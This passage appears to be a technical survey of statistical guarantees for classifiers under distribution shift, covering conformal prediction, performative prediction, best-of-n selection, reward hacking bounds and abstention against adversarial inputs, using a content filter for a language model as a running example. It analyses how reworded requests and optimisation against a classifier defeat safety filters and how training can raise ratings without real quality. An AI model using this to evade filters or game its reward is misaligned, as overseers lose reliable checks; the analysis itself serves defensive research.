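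However, unlabelled data may not improve on this crude bound. For the filter, B = 6 gives a bound of 8.7%, while the true error rate is 3.7%. Technical requests already have the maximum weight, so mistakes on them contribute three percentage points. Ordinary requests have an average weight of 0.737, but the average would still be 0.737 if the weight were 6 for those the filter gets wrong and 0.684 for the rest. Mistakes on ordinary requests could then contribute 5.7 points instead of 0.7, for a total of 8.7%.

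If those mistakes follow no detectable pattern, the unlabelled traffic looks the same in both cases until individual requests start to repeat. The estimate of 3.7% therefore relies on the assumption that weights are equal within each kind of request, and 8.7% is the lowest bound that covariate shift and B = 6 alone can justify.

We cannot establish B from samples either. Urner shows how to estimate the ratio of source to target probability for a limited collection of regions, such as boxes, if those regions are not too rare under Q. But a region can have a moderate ratio overall while some inputs within it have a very large one.

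### Finite-sample guarantees when w is unknown

Without a known B, even prediction sets cannot offer a useful finite-sample guarantee, which is why the guarantee of Qiu and colleagues is only asymptotic. Their negative result concerns continuous inputs and outcomes under covariate shift and overlap, with no limit on w. Suppose that for every such shift, a method's sets miss the correct outcome with probability at most α, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of samples. Their Lemma 1 says that for almost every possible outcome y,

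$$\Pr\big(y\notin \hat C(X)\big)\ \le\ \alpha+\delta,$$

where X is a new input from Q and Ĉ(X) is its prediction set. With α = 10% and δ = 5%, the sets contain almost every conceivable outcome at least 85% of the time. This is true even if P and Q are identical and outcomes are easy to predict. Qiu and colleagues note that a similar result holds for discrete labels. If the same inequality applies to two labels, at least 70% of the sets contain both.

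The reason is that distributions over continuous inputs can differ in ways that samples are unlikely to reveal. Suppose we divide the input space into cells so small that probably no two sampled inputs share one, and mark half the cells at random. All target inputs fall in marked cells, where the outcome is always y, but only one source input in a billion does. Covariate shift holds because the cell is part of the input, and overlap holds because P can produce inputs in marked cells. But the samples will almost certainly look like they came from a world without marked cells, where y might be absurd. In the marked world, the set can miss y with probability at most δ because of an unlucky sample and at most α because of an ordinary miss, so it must contain y with probability at least 1 − α − δ. Since the method cannot distinguish the two worlds, it must include y equally often in both.

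The formal proof uses a theorem by Shah and Peters about tests of conditional independence. Covariate shift means that, given the input, the outcome is independent of whether the example came from P or Q. With continuous inputs, no valid test can reliably detect violations of conditional independence in general, so a finite sample could reveal very little of what the covariate shift assumption rules out.

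The marked world requires weights of about a billion, so a known upper limit B on the weights rules it out if B is smaller than that. Calibrating at α/B then gives a valid finite-sample guarantee. A guarantee is also possible if the weights w are known, if there are only a few kinds of input, or if the densities are assumed to be constant within bins large enough to estimate.

### Protection against every covariate shift

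A developer might try to avoid estimating w by building prediction sets that keep their coverage under every covariate shift. This requires coverage of at least 1 − α on every input, except possibly on a set of inputs with probability zero under P. Let c(x) be the coverage on input x. If c(x) is below 1 − α throughout some region with positive probability under P, then restricting P to that region gives a covariate shift with overlap under which coverage is too low. Conversely, if c(x) is at least 1 − α everywhere, coverage is high enough under every covariate shift, because coverage under Q is the average of c(x) over Q's inputs.

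Calibrating each kind of input separately guarantees coverage for each kind when there are only a few, but Angelopoulos and colleagues treat continuous inputs as a separate, impossible case. A calibration sample of 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of missing a region that contains one input in a million, so the labels there could be anything. A method that guarantees 90% coverage in every such region, however small, therefore has to include each label in about 90% of its prediction sets. With two possible labels, at least about 80% of the sets then contain both.

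In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2021), Barber, Candès and colleagues considered prediction sets with coverage of at least 1 − α on every region whose probability is at least κ. For continuous inputs, they proved that such sets cannot be smaller on average than the smallest sets with overall coverage of 1 − ακ. Restricting P to a region of probability κ gives a density ratio of 1/κ there, so κ corresponds to 1/B. The required overall coverage is then 1 − α/B, the same level that calibrating at α/B gives. Ignoring the weights gives larger sets than necessary when w is known, but little can improve on it if the sets must keep 1 − α coverage under every covariate shift with a density ratio of up to B.

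Protecting against a smaller family of shifts is easier, and Gibbs, Cherian and Candès describe a method for doing so in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*. The developer chooses features of the input, and the method replaces the constant threshold with a weighted sum of those features, fitted to the calibration scores. Marginal coverage then holds under every covariate shift whose density ratio is also a weighted sum of those features.

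For the filter, the features could be two indicators, one for ordinary requests and one for technical ones. The method then calibrates each kind separately, so coverage could still fail if the texts within one kind changed. More features protect against more shifts, but the prediction sets become too large unless the number of features is small compared with the calibration sample.

### Predicting accuracy from unlabelled data

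Several methods nevertheless estimate a classifier's error rate on new data without labels, often successfully. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed one, average thresholded confidence, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation examples below it equals the validation error rate. The predicted error rate in deployment is the share of unlabelled inputs below the same threshold.

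Suppose the filter has low confidence on 1% of ordinary requests and 10% of technical ones, matching its error rates. When technical requests rise to 30% of traffic, the method correctly predicts an overall error rate of 3.7%. But if the operator bans a topic that it used to permit, the inputs and confidences stay the same, so the prediction does not change even though the error rate rises. The method also fails if the filter makes high-confidence errors on requests in a new language.

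On a range of image and text benchmarks, the estimates from Garg and colleagues' method were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They also proved that, without assumptions about the shift, identifying a classifier's accuracy is as hard as finding the best classifier. One direction follows because anyone who could measure every classifier's accuracy without labels could pick the most accurate one. The benchmark results are evidence that confidence and accuracy often fall together, and they support predictions for similar shifts, but they do not give an upper bound on the error rate under a new shift.

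In 2023, Rosenfeld and Garg aimed for an upper bound in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. They train a second classifier, h′, to agree with the deployed classifier h on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. Let

$$D(h')=\Pr_Q(h'\ne h)-\Pr_P(h'\ne h).$$

If h′ were the true labelling rule, D(h′) would equal the increase in h's error rate. So if training finds an h′ whose D is at least as large as the true rule's, err_Q(h) is at most err_P(h) + D(h′), plus an allowance for sampling error.

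The example of the odd and even thousandths shows what this condition excludes. Suppose h outputs 0 everywhere, so it makes no mistakes on the source. If h′ has to be a threshold classifier, D is at most 0.002 and the bound is about 0.2%, but the true error rate is 100% if the target labels are all 1. An unrestricted h′ could disagree with h on every even point and none of the odd ones, which would make the bound 100% whatever the target labels were.

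Rosenfeld and Garg report that their condition held on virtually all the benchmark shifts they tested. This is better support than most methods have, and the condition is easier to interpret than an unknown λ. But checking the condition for a new deployment requires target labels, which the method is meant to work without.

### How many labels are enough

With a modest number of labels from Q, none of these assumptions is needed. If people label 300 randomly chosen deployed requests and find that the classifier got 11 wrong, the exact 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 6%. This bound is valid whatever caused the shift, and it is lower than the 8.7% that the developer could certify from B = 6 with unlimited validation labels.

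Guarantees for each class need more labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies prediction sets that must cover every class separately, for example acceptable and unacceptable requests. It again constructs two worlds with the same source labels and target inputs. In the second world, one class also occurs in a region where its scores are high, so covering it requires a higher threshold. Any method that covers the class in both worlds without target labels must include it unnecessarily often in the first.

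With target labels, they calibrate each class separately using exact binomial calculations. For K classes, a finite threshold requires at least

$$\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

labelled examples per class. With α = 10% and δ = 5%, this is 42 per class for two classes and 85 for 182 classes, or 15,470 labels in total. Estimating every threshold to within ε takes a number per class proportional to (ln K)/ε², and Han and colleagues prove that no method using fixed numbers of labels per class can improve on this rate in general.

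People may also have to label many examples to find enough from a rare class. If 2% of deployed requests are unacceptable, finding 42 requires labeling about 2,100 randomly chosen requests on average. In experiments on action recognition and images, coverage was sometimes good overall but failed severely on individual classes. Calibrating each class on source labels helped with some shifts but failed with others.

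## Shift caused by optimising against the classifier

A few hundred labelled examples from deployment bound the error rate under the deployment distribution Q they were drawn from, but Q may depend on the classifier. People can reword rejected requests until the classifier accepts them, and a developer can train a language model to write answers that it accepts. Q may therefore change each time the classifier changes.

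This shift can happen without any manipulation. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that predicts the fastest road, so many drivers take that road and it becomes congested. In another of the paper's examples, a family buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict success at school. The family's behaviour illustrates Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

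### A distribution for every model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, describe this dependence with a distribution map, D(θ). It gives the distribution of inputs and labels that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. A change in the data that the deployment itself brings about is a performative shift. The map is ε-sensitive if

$$W\big(D(\theta),D(\theta')\big)\ \le\ \varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

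for every pair of models, where W is the Wasserstein distance. A developer who knew ε could therefore calculate the radius of a Wasserstein set before deploying an update. In practice, people's reactions to earlier updates are usually the only evidence about ε.

An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how a prediction can partly fulfil itself. An input x is +1 or −1, the model predicts a positive outcome with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx. Let μ and ε both be 0.2. For x = +1, the true probability is 70% before deployment, so the developer sets θ = 0.2. Deploying that model raises the probability to 74%, retraining raises θ to 0.24, and further rounds bring it to 0.25. The outcome then occurs 75% of the time, as the model predicts, so retraining returns the same model. They call such a model performatively stable.

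A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss on the data that it produces. Here it has θ = 1/3 and predicts 83% for an outcome that occurs 77% of the time. This overconfidence makes the outcomes more predictable, which lowers the average squared error to 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The number β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data and the parameters, and γ is the least curvature of the loss. The argument has three steps:

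1. Two models a distance Δ apart produce data distributions at most εΔ apart.
2. This changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεΔ.
3. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, its minimum moves by at most βεΔ/γ.

Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1. If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never converge. For example, if senders avoid a phrase whenever the filter checks for it and use it again when the filter doesn't, retraining on the latest data could remove and restore the check forever.

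Under similar conditions, every stable model is within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. But neither property implies a low error rate. If 20% of requests are unacceptable and senders can always disguise them perfectly, a filter that accepts everything is both stable and optimal but has an error rate of 20%. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that stability is easier to check than optimality because it involves only the data that one model produces, while checking optimality requires knowing what data every other model would have produced.

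The sensitivity condition also fails for some common uses of predictions. Some American schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, so a tiny change in the prediction can cause a large change in the outcome. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove a stability result without this condition for any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If the developer runs such an algorithm for T rounds and then picks one of its T models at random for each case, the mixture is stable up to an error of Regret(T)/T, where Regret(T) is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best fixed model.

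The proof works because no-regret guarantees hold even when an opponent chooses each round's data after seeing the model, and people who react to a model are no worse than such an opponent. For convex losses, gradient descent gives an error proportional to 1/√T. Finding a single stable model can be much harder, and one may not exist. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 result that finding one is PPAD-hard in general once εβ/γ exceeds 1, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

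The paper's own example shows that a stable mixture may still predict poorly. The model outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the number is low and 0 if it is high. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the output alternate between 0 and 1. Retraining on all past outcomes makes it settle near ½, and the resulting mixture is nearly stable. Its squared error is about ¼, the same as predicting 50% for a fair coin. No model can do better, since the outcome is always the value farther from the prediction.

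### Vehicles that react to one another

The same feedback arises when a vehicle uses conformal prediction to decide how much room to leave around others. Changing this margin changes how the vehicle drives, and other drivers respond. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift. Its method recalibrates the margin on trajectories collected under the current planner, deploys the new margin and repeats. The procedure converges if L₁L₂ < 1, where L₁ bounds how much the margin changes with the trajectories and L₂ bounds how much the trajectories change with the margin. In simulations with two or three agents, the procedure improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

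Convergence does not make the intermediate rounds safe. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a safety margin measured on safe calibration runs makes a controller unsafe. The system is safe when its position x is at or above 0. The controller's model assumes that an input u moves the system at speed u, but the true speed is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction wrong. During calibration the input is always negative, which moves the system away from the edge, and every run is safe. The controller then adds the measured model error as a safety margin. Near the edge, this margin makes the controller apply a large positive input, which pushes the system out of the safe region, and a larger margin pushes it out faster.

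Their remedy is to limit how far each update can change the trajectories, and to enlarge the conformal margin by the largest increase in model error that such a change could cause. Calculating that limit requires knowing how sensitive the trajectories are to the controller.

### Keeping the best of n

Sometimes the developer knows exactly how the optimisation works. Suppose a language model generates n independent answers to a request, a classifier rates them, and the system keeps the one with the highest rating. P is the distribution of single answers, and Q is the distribution of the answers the system keeps. The system can keep answer x only if at least one of the n candidates is x, which has probability at most n·p(x). The density ratio q(x)/p(x) is therefore at most n, however the classifier rates the answers.

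Suppose that 0.1% of single answers are bad but get the top rating. In the worst case, the system keeps a bad answer whenever at least one of the candidates is bad, which has probability

$$1-(1-0.001)^n .$$

For n = 100 this is 9.5%, and the limit on the density ratio gives 10%. A classifier that makes dangerous mistakes on one answer in a thousand can therefore make them on nearly one in ten answers after selection.

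If the ratings have no ties, the exact density ratio is nFⁿ⁻¹, where F is the share of single answers with a lower rating. The KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). For n = 100, the KL divergence is 3.6 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 49. The table shows the highest possible rate of bad answers given each kind of knowledge. For the divergences, it uses the two-coin bounds.

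| What the developer knows | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The selection rule | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| The density ratio is at most n | 1.0% | 10% | 100% |
| The chi-squared divergence | 6.6% | 22% | 71% |
| The KL divergence | 29% | 62% | 90% |

The KL bound is as high as 62% because it covers distributions that selection from 100 candidates could never produce, such as one that makes every bad answer 620 times as common. A bound based on how the answers were selected is therefore much tighter than one based only on the KL divergence.

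The worst case also assumes that no good answer is rated higher than a bad one. If every bad answer were rated higher than exactly 99% of answers, its density ratio would be 100 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37, and 3.7% of the kept answers would be bad. If bad answers were spread evenly over the ratings, selection would leave their share at 0.1%.

A developer who controls the selection can also run it before deployment and label the winners. These winners are drawn from Q, so the ordinary binomial bound applies. With no bad answers among 29 winners, the 95% upper bound is just under 10%. Reaching the same bound through the density ratio would require about 3,000 labelled single answers, none of them both top-rated and bad.

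### Prolonged training

Training can repeat the selection. If a developer trains a model to reproduce the winners from groups of ten, and does this three times, the density ratio can reach 10³ = 1,000. This limit holds only if the model reproduces the winners' distribution exactly. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of answers directly, and after many updates an answer that was one in a billion may be common. The best-of-n calculation then gives no bound for any n.

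Developers often penalise the rating during training by subtracting κ times the model's KL divergence from the original model. The optimal model then gives each answer x a probability proportional to p(x)exp(s(x)/κ), where p(x) is the answer's probability under the original model and s(x) is its rating. If ratings lie between 0 and 1, the optimal model's density ratio to the original is at most exp(1/κ), or 148 for κ = 0.2. But training rarely reaches the exact optimum, and other models can exceed this limit. The measured KL divergence is a poor substitute for the limit. If 0.1% of the original model's answers are bad, a divergence of only 0.1 nats allows that share to rise to 3.7%.

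Reward hacking occurs when training raises the rating without the improvement in quality that the rating is supposed to measure. Many training methods rest on the idea that a new model's risk is at most the original model's risk plus a penalty that grows with the divergence between them. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, trace it to work by Kakade and Langford in 2002. A version for reward hacking follows from the correlation r between rating and true quality under P. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages under P. The rating is then r times the quality, plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with quality and has standard deviation √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, changing P to Q can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). So, for a positive r,

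$$\mathbb E_Q[\text{quality}]\ \ge\ \frac1r\Big(\mathbb E_Q[\text{rating}]-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(Q\,\|\,P)}\Big).$$

Let r be 0.9 and let the ratings be normally distributed. Choosing the best of 10 raises the average rating by 1.5 standard deviations, and the bound guarantees that quality rises by at least 0.7. Choosing the best of 100 raises the average rating by 2.5, but the bound then allows quality to fall by 0.6.

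If the remainder is normally distributed under P, a similar bound holds with 2 KL in place of χ². For the best of 100, it guarantees an improvement of about 1.5 standard deviations. The bound needs an assumption about the remainder's tails, because if they are heavy enough, a distribution can have a tiny KL divergence from P and an arbitrarily large average remainder. To use either bound, the developer also has to estimate r from labelled answers under P.

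### When the calibration data shape the inputs

Weighted conformal prediction requires a Q that does not depend on the calibration sample. Protein engineers often violate this condition, because they train a model on proteins they have measured and then use it to propose new ones. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this feedback covariate shift. The inputs depend on the earlier data, but the distribution of outcomes for a given input stays the same.

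If data are plentiful, the engineer can train the model on one part and calibrate on another. Given the trained model, the distribution of proposals is fixed and independent of the calibration data, so the usual weighted method works. It also works for a frozen filter with its own calibration set, as long as nobody uses that set to choose the deployed inputs.

When data are too scarce to split, Fannjiang and colleagues use every example for both training and calibration. To test a candidate outcome y for a proposed protein x, they compute, for each training example, the probability that the procedure would have proposed that example's protein if (x, y) had replaced the example in the training data. The example's weight is this probability divided by the protein's probability under P. The weights therefore depend on y as well as on the inputs. With exact weights, coverage is at least 1 − α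 for any number of examples. The method generally requires training a model for every combination of example and candidate outcome, but for some models, including ridge regression, n + 1 fits are enough.

One test of the method used 8,192 variants of two fluorescent proteins, all with measured brightness. The design procedure chose each variant with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness), so a larger λ meant stronger optimisation. With a target of 90% and 2,000 trials per setting, coverage on the blue measurements never exceeded 92.4%, so the method was not very conservative. But with 96 or 192 training examples and λ = 6, many intervals contained the whole range of possible brightness.

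The intervals also showed where optimisation stopped being useful. On the red measurements, predicted brightness kept rising with λ, so the predictions alone gave no reason to stop. Above λ = 2, however, the lower end of the interval was less and less likely to exceed the brightness of a known parent protein.

In a larger test, the proteins formed the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. A neural network trained on over seven million sequences guided the design, and another 10,000 sequences were used for calibration. Coverage was close to 90% at every strength of optimisation from λ = 1 to 7. Almost no intervals were infinite up to λ = 4, but more than 17% were infinite at λ = 7. Engineers know the density ratio in such experiments because they chose the design distribution, but a filter's developer has no formula for how senders will reword their requests.

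### Many rounds of feedback

Design often continues for several rounds, each using the results of earlier ones. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) extend the argument to this case in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*. As in ordinary weighted conformal prediction, each example's weight is the probability that it is the new one, given all the examples but not their order. They prove that such weights give valid coverage for any joint distribution that has a density, though computing them generally requires the density and a sum over every ordering. For repeated design, the sum is smaller because the factors for the outcomes cancel and the initial examples are interchangeable, but 32 initial examples and five rounds still leave about 52 million terms. Using only the two most recent rounds reduces this to 1,332 terms, but gives an approximation without the formal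 guarantee.

In experiments with the fluorescent proteins, the two-round approximation kept coverage above the target in all five rounds, while the one-round method fell below it in rounds two to four. With a neural network and ten rounds, approximations using three or four rounds also kept coverage on target, though some intervals were infinite. In active learning, where a model chooses which examples to have labelled, the three-round approximation maintained coverage for 70 steps, while the comparison methods did not.

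### Moving the threshold in small steps

These conformal methods widen the prediction sets to allow for a shift that has already been chosen. A developer can instead limit the shift so that the risk stays acceptable. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a decision threshold λ, where a higher λ is more cautious and the highest value causes no loss. The method assumes that changing λ by Δ moves the distribution of losses by a Wasserstein distance of at most γΔ, and that the user can supply an upper bound τ on γ.

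The algorithm starts at the safest threshold. In each round, the user collects n labelled cases under the current threshold, λ′, and finds the lowest new threshold λ for which

$$\hat R(\lambda)+c+\tau(\lambda'-\lambda)\ \le\ \alpha.$$

Here R̂(λ) is the average loss that λ would have caused on those cases, and c allows for sampling error. The last term allows for people's reaction to the change. With τ = 1.4, lowering the threshold by 0.05 uses seven percentage points of the permitted risk. The process ends when the steps become too small. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold along the way has a risk of at most α, and the final one has a risk of at least α − Δα, where Δα is a tolerance the user sets.

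Li and colleagues tested this on credit records, half of them from people who had fallen seriously behind on payments. The loss was the share of all applicants who received automatic approval and then fell behind. Simulated applicants could lower their predicted risk by 0.3, and did so whenever that was enough for approval. With α = 30%, Δα = 8.2 percentage points, δ = 10% and 2,000 cases per round, the algorithm kept the risk within its limits when τ was at least γ, and for some smaller values of τ.

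Another version required the average of the worst 10% of losses to stay below 0.25. It needed 10,000 cases per round because only 6.4% of borrowers fell behind and the rest provided no information about the loss.

The experimenters could verify that γ was at most 1.38 because they had programmed the applicants' reactions. A real lender would have to guess γ before seeing how applicants respond. The method also needs labels from every round of deployment, and loan labels may take years to arrive.

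### Capping the density ratio

When the optimised system is a model with known output probabilities, the developer can cap the density ratio directly. Conformal policy control starts from a safe policy, π₀, whose risk is already at most α, and an optimised policy, π. (A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as each answer to a request.) It deploys a compromise,

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \min\big(\pi(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big).$$

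A small β gives almost the safe policy, and a large one gives almost the optimised policy. To choose β, the developer uses labelled actions from earlier policies, starting with the safe one:

1. For a very small β, weight the past losses to estimate the risk of π^(β), and add an allowance for the worst possible loss on the next action.
2. If the total is at most α, increase β and repeat.
3. At the first failure, go back to the last value that passed, and sample from that policy by rejection.

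The cap has the same role as n in best-of-n selection, except that the data determine its value. Since β depends on the calibration data, the guaranteed limit on expected loss is slightly higher than α. For losses between 0 and B, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most α + max(α, B − α)·η, where η limits the average relative change in β when one calibration example replaces another. With α = 20%, B = 1 and η = 5%, the limit is 24%. The guarantee requires exact weights, which take too much computation, so in their experiments they approximate the weights by treating all the past policies as a single mixture.

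In active learning on three datasets, the method kept the rate of forbidden choices at its target of 20% while the model's test error fell. A harder test used a small language model to improve sequences of 32 symbols, some of which broke hidden rules. Over 80% of the model's proposals soon broke the rules without control, but with control the rate followed the chosen target, α. Setting α above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A tolerance of 60% is reasonable for a computer search that can discard its failures, but not for most deployed classifiers.

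The guarantee is also an average over calibration samples. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, instead aim for a risk of at most α with probability 1 − δ in each round. They assume a safe policy and a finite list of candidate policies, each giving every action at least some minimum probability. To approximate the weights, they make a table of the probability that each past policy gave to each action, and alternately rescale its rows and columns until each sums to 1. They then use random simulations to estimate a margin that covers the largest underestimate of risk across the candidates. A candidate is eligible only if its estimated risk plus this margin is at most α. If none is eligible, the system uses the safe policy.

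Because the margin covers all the candidates at once, the system can deploy whichever eligible policy has the best reward. But the guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't establish safety in the early rounds, when there are few data. In a breast cancer task that began with 50 examples and added 20 per round, the aim was to miss at most 4% of cancers with δ = 10%. The method met this high-probability target over 500 runs. It also met its targets in a stock-picking task and on safety questions for a language model, but the language-model experiment didn't test feedback because the sequence of models was fixed in advance.

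## Inputs chosen by an adversary: abstaining, testing and monitoring

A developer who optimises a model against a classifier can limit how far the optimisation moves the model. An adversary is not bound by such a limit and can build inputs that defeat a given classifier. Each of the earlier guarantees depends on an assumption that an adversary can violate.

| Guarantee | What it requires | What an adversary can do |
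|---|---|---|
| Binomial bound, split conformal prediction | Deployed inputs come from P | Send something else |
| Importance weighting, weighted conformal prediction | Q is fixed beforehand and w is known | Choose Q after studying the classifier |
| Calibrating at α/B | w is at most B | Make a rare input common enough to exceed any B |
| f-divergence sets | Q is within ρ of P | Send only mistakes, which for the filter lie 4.2 nats away |
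| Wasserstein sets | Inputs move only a little | Make large, visible changes |
| Performative risk control | People react gradually to a new threshold | React all at once |
| Labels from deployment | Later inputs follow the same Q | Change approach after the labelling |

An adversary who finds one request that the filter misclassifies can send it repeatedly. If the filter has to answer every request, no upper bound below 100% on its error rate is valid against such an adversary.

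### Permission to abstain

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, obtained a guarantee for arbitrary test inputs by changing the task in two ways. The classifier may abstain, and the learner sees the unlabelled test inputs before deciding where to abstain. The result is a selective classifier, which consists of an ordinary classifier h and a set S of inputs that it will answer. If f is the correct labelling rule, the guarantee limits two quantities:

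$$\text{err}_Q=\Pr_Q\big(h(x)\ne f(x),\ x\in S\big),\qquad \text{rej}_P=\Pr_P(x\notin S).$$

The limit on rejections applies to P, even though the classifier will be used on Q, because Q might consist entirely of inputs about which the source labels give no information. No algorithm can guarantee answers on most such inputs without risking many errors. Limiting rejections under P still rules out the trivial solution of rejecting everything.

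Abstaining and seeing the test inputs first are both necessary changes to the task. If P always produces the same input, its labels carry no information about any other input, and only abstention can prevent errors. Abstention alone isn't enough, because an adversary who knows S can look for an input in S that the classifier mislabels and submit it repeatedly. A learner who sees the test inputs first can notice that they are concentrated in one place.

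### Intervals on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers, and the correct label is 1 inside an unknown interval and 0 outside it. The learner has 10,000 labelled numbers from P and 10,000 unlabelled test numbers.

If some of the numbers in the sample are labelled 1, every number between the lowest and highest of these must also be a 1. Every number beyond the nearest labelled 0 on either side must be a 0. The label is uncertain only in the two gaps between, so a learner that abstains in both makes no errors.

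The problem is harder when all the labelled numbers have label 0. The interval could then lie in any of the 10,001 gaps between them, counting the two ends. If the learner answers 0 everywhere, an adversary can put the whole test batch inside the interval. If the learner abstains in every gap, it abstains on nearly every new number from P.

If the learner can see the test batch, it can reject every gap that contains more than 100 test numbers and answer 0 elsewhere. The interval fits inside one gap, so the learner makes at most 100 mistakes, or 1% of the batch. At most 99 gaps can contain more than 100 test numbers. Even if the adversary fills the 99 widest gaps, those gaps contain only about 5.6% of P's probability when P is continuous.

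### How the algorithm decides what to reject

Rejectron, an algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues, extends this idea to other classes of classifiers. It assumes that the correct rule f belongs to a known class C and is the same for both sets of inputs.

1. Train a classifier h from C that agrees with all the source labels.
2. Find another classifier c in C that also agrees with them, but disagrees with h on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
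3. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of the test batch, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop and answer the remaining inputs with h.

The correct rule f is one of the candidates in step 2, so if h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, the algorithm would have found that much disagreement and continued. When it stops, h is therefore wrong on at most a fraction ε of the batch.

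Rejections are limited because C is simple. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and a few classifiers from C can describe the whole rejected region. The algorithm never rejects any of the n labelled examples, which are random draws from P, so a region this simple probably has little probability under P. If C contained every possible classifier, c could disagree with h on everything except the labelled examples, and the algorithm could reject every new input.

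The theorem measures complexity by the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in C can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2. Suppose that an adversary sees the classifier, the training data and n ordinary test inputs, and replaces as many of these inputs as it likes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the altered batch that gets a wrong answer and the share of the original inputs that fall outside S are each at most

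$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{n}}+\frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For intervals and δ = 5%, this is 7.6% with 10,000 examples of each kind and 0.9% with a million. For a class with d = 1,000, a limit of 1% requires about 600 million examples of each kind. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the theorem gives no useful figure for them. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, apart from the logarithmic factor, the dependence on √(d/n) is unavoidable in general.

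The guarantee weakens if no classifier in C is perfect. When the best classifier has a 1% error rate on both P and Q, no algorithm can guarantee that the error and rejection rates are both below 3.5%. The guarantee does not hold if the labelling rule changes.

Experiments on handwritten letters tested a simpler version, which rejects whatever a detector can tell apart from the source data. One test batch mixed ordinary lower-case letters with capitals, and another mixed them with near-copies of letters that the classifier had got wrong. At a suitable threshold, the method made few errors on both batches and rejected few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a network that decides when to abstain without seeing the test batch, had an error rate of 0.8% on the letters it accepted from the batch with capitals, but it failed on the near-copies, as the theory predicts.

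### When the classifier rejects nearly everything

err_Q is the share of all inputs, including rejected ones, that the classifier answers wrongly. If the classifier rejects 95% of Q and answers 1% of Q wrongly, err_Q is 1%, but a fifth of the classifier's answers are wrong.

Two inequalities limit how much of Q it can reject:

$$\text{rej}_Q\le \text{rej}_P+\text{TV}(P,Q),\qquad \Pr_Q\big(x\notin S,\ w(x)\le\Lambda\big)\le\Lambda\,\text{rej}_P.$$

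For the rise in technical requests, suppose rej_P is 1%. The total variation is 0.25, so the first inequality limits the rejection rate on deployed requests to at most 26%. No weight exceeds 6, so the second limits it to at most 6%. If Q has no overlap with P, the classifier could reject every deployed request without violating either inequality.

The guarantee's usefulness depends on what happens to rejected requests. If the operator blocks them, unfamiliar attacks achieve little, but this also blocks honest requests in a new language. If people review them, an adversary can overwhelm the reviewers. An error limit of 1% also allows 10,000 mistakes in a batch of a million requests, so the guarantee offers little protection when a single successful attack does serious harm.

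The algorithm also cannot judge a batch until the whole batch has arrived. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a system that has to answer immediately could run the check daily and flag earlier inputs for inspection. An attack could then succeed for up to a day before anyone noticed.

### Putting a price on abstention

A natural way to weigh rejections against errors is to give each a cost. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, charge 1 for a mistake and a smaller amount, a, for abstaining. Their algorithm considers every rule in C that fits the source labels, and chooses where to abstain so that the highest possible cost under any of these rules is as low as possible. If an adversary alters a share m of the n test inputs, the average cost per input is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

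$$a\,m+\frac{2d\log_2(2n)+\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The first term is the average cost if someone identified the altered inputs and the classifier abstained on exactly those. For intervals with 10,000 examples of each kind, the second term is 0.6%, far below the 7.6% in the earlier theorem. If a review costs a twentieth as much as a mistake and the adversary alters 10% of the batch, the limit on the average cost is 1.1% of the cost of a mistake. If the adversary alters everything, the limit is 5.6%, slightly more than the cost of reviewing every input.

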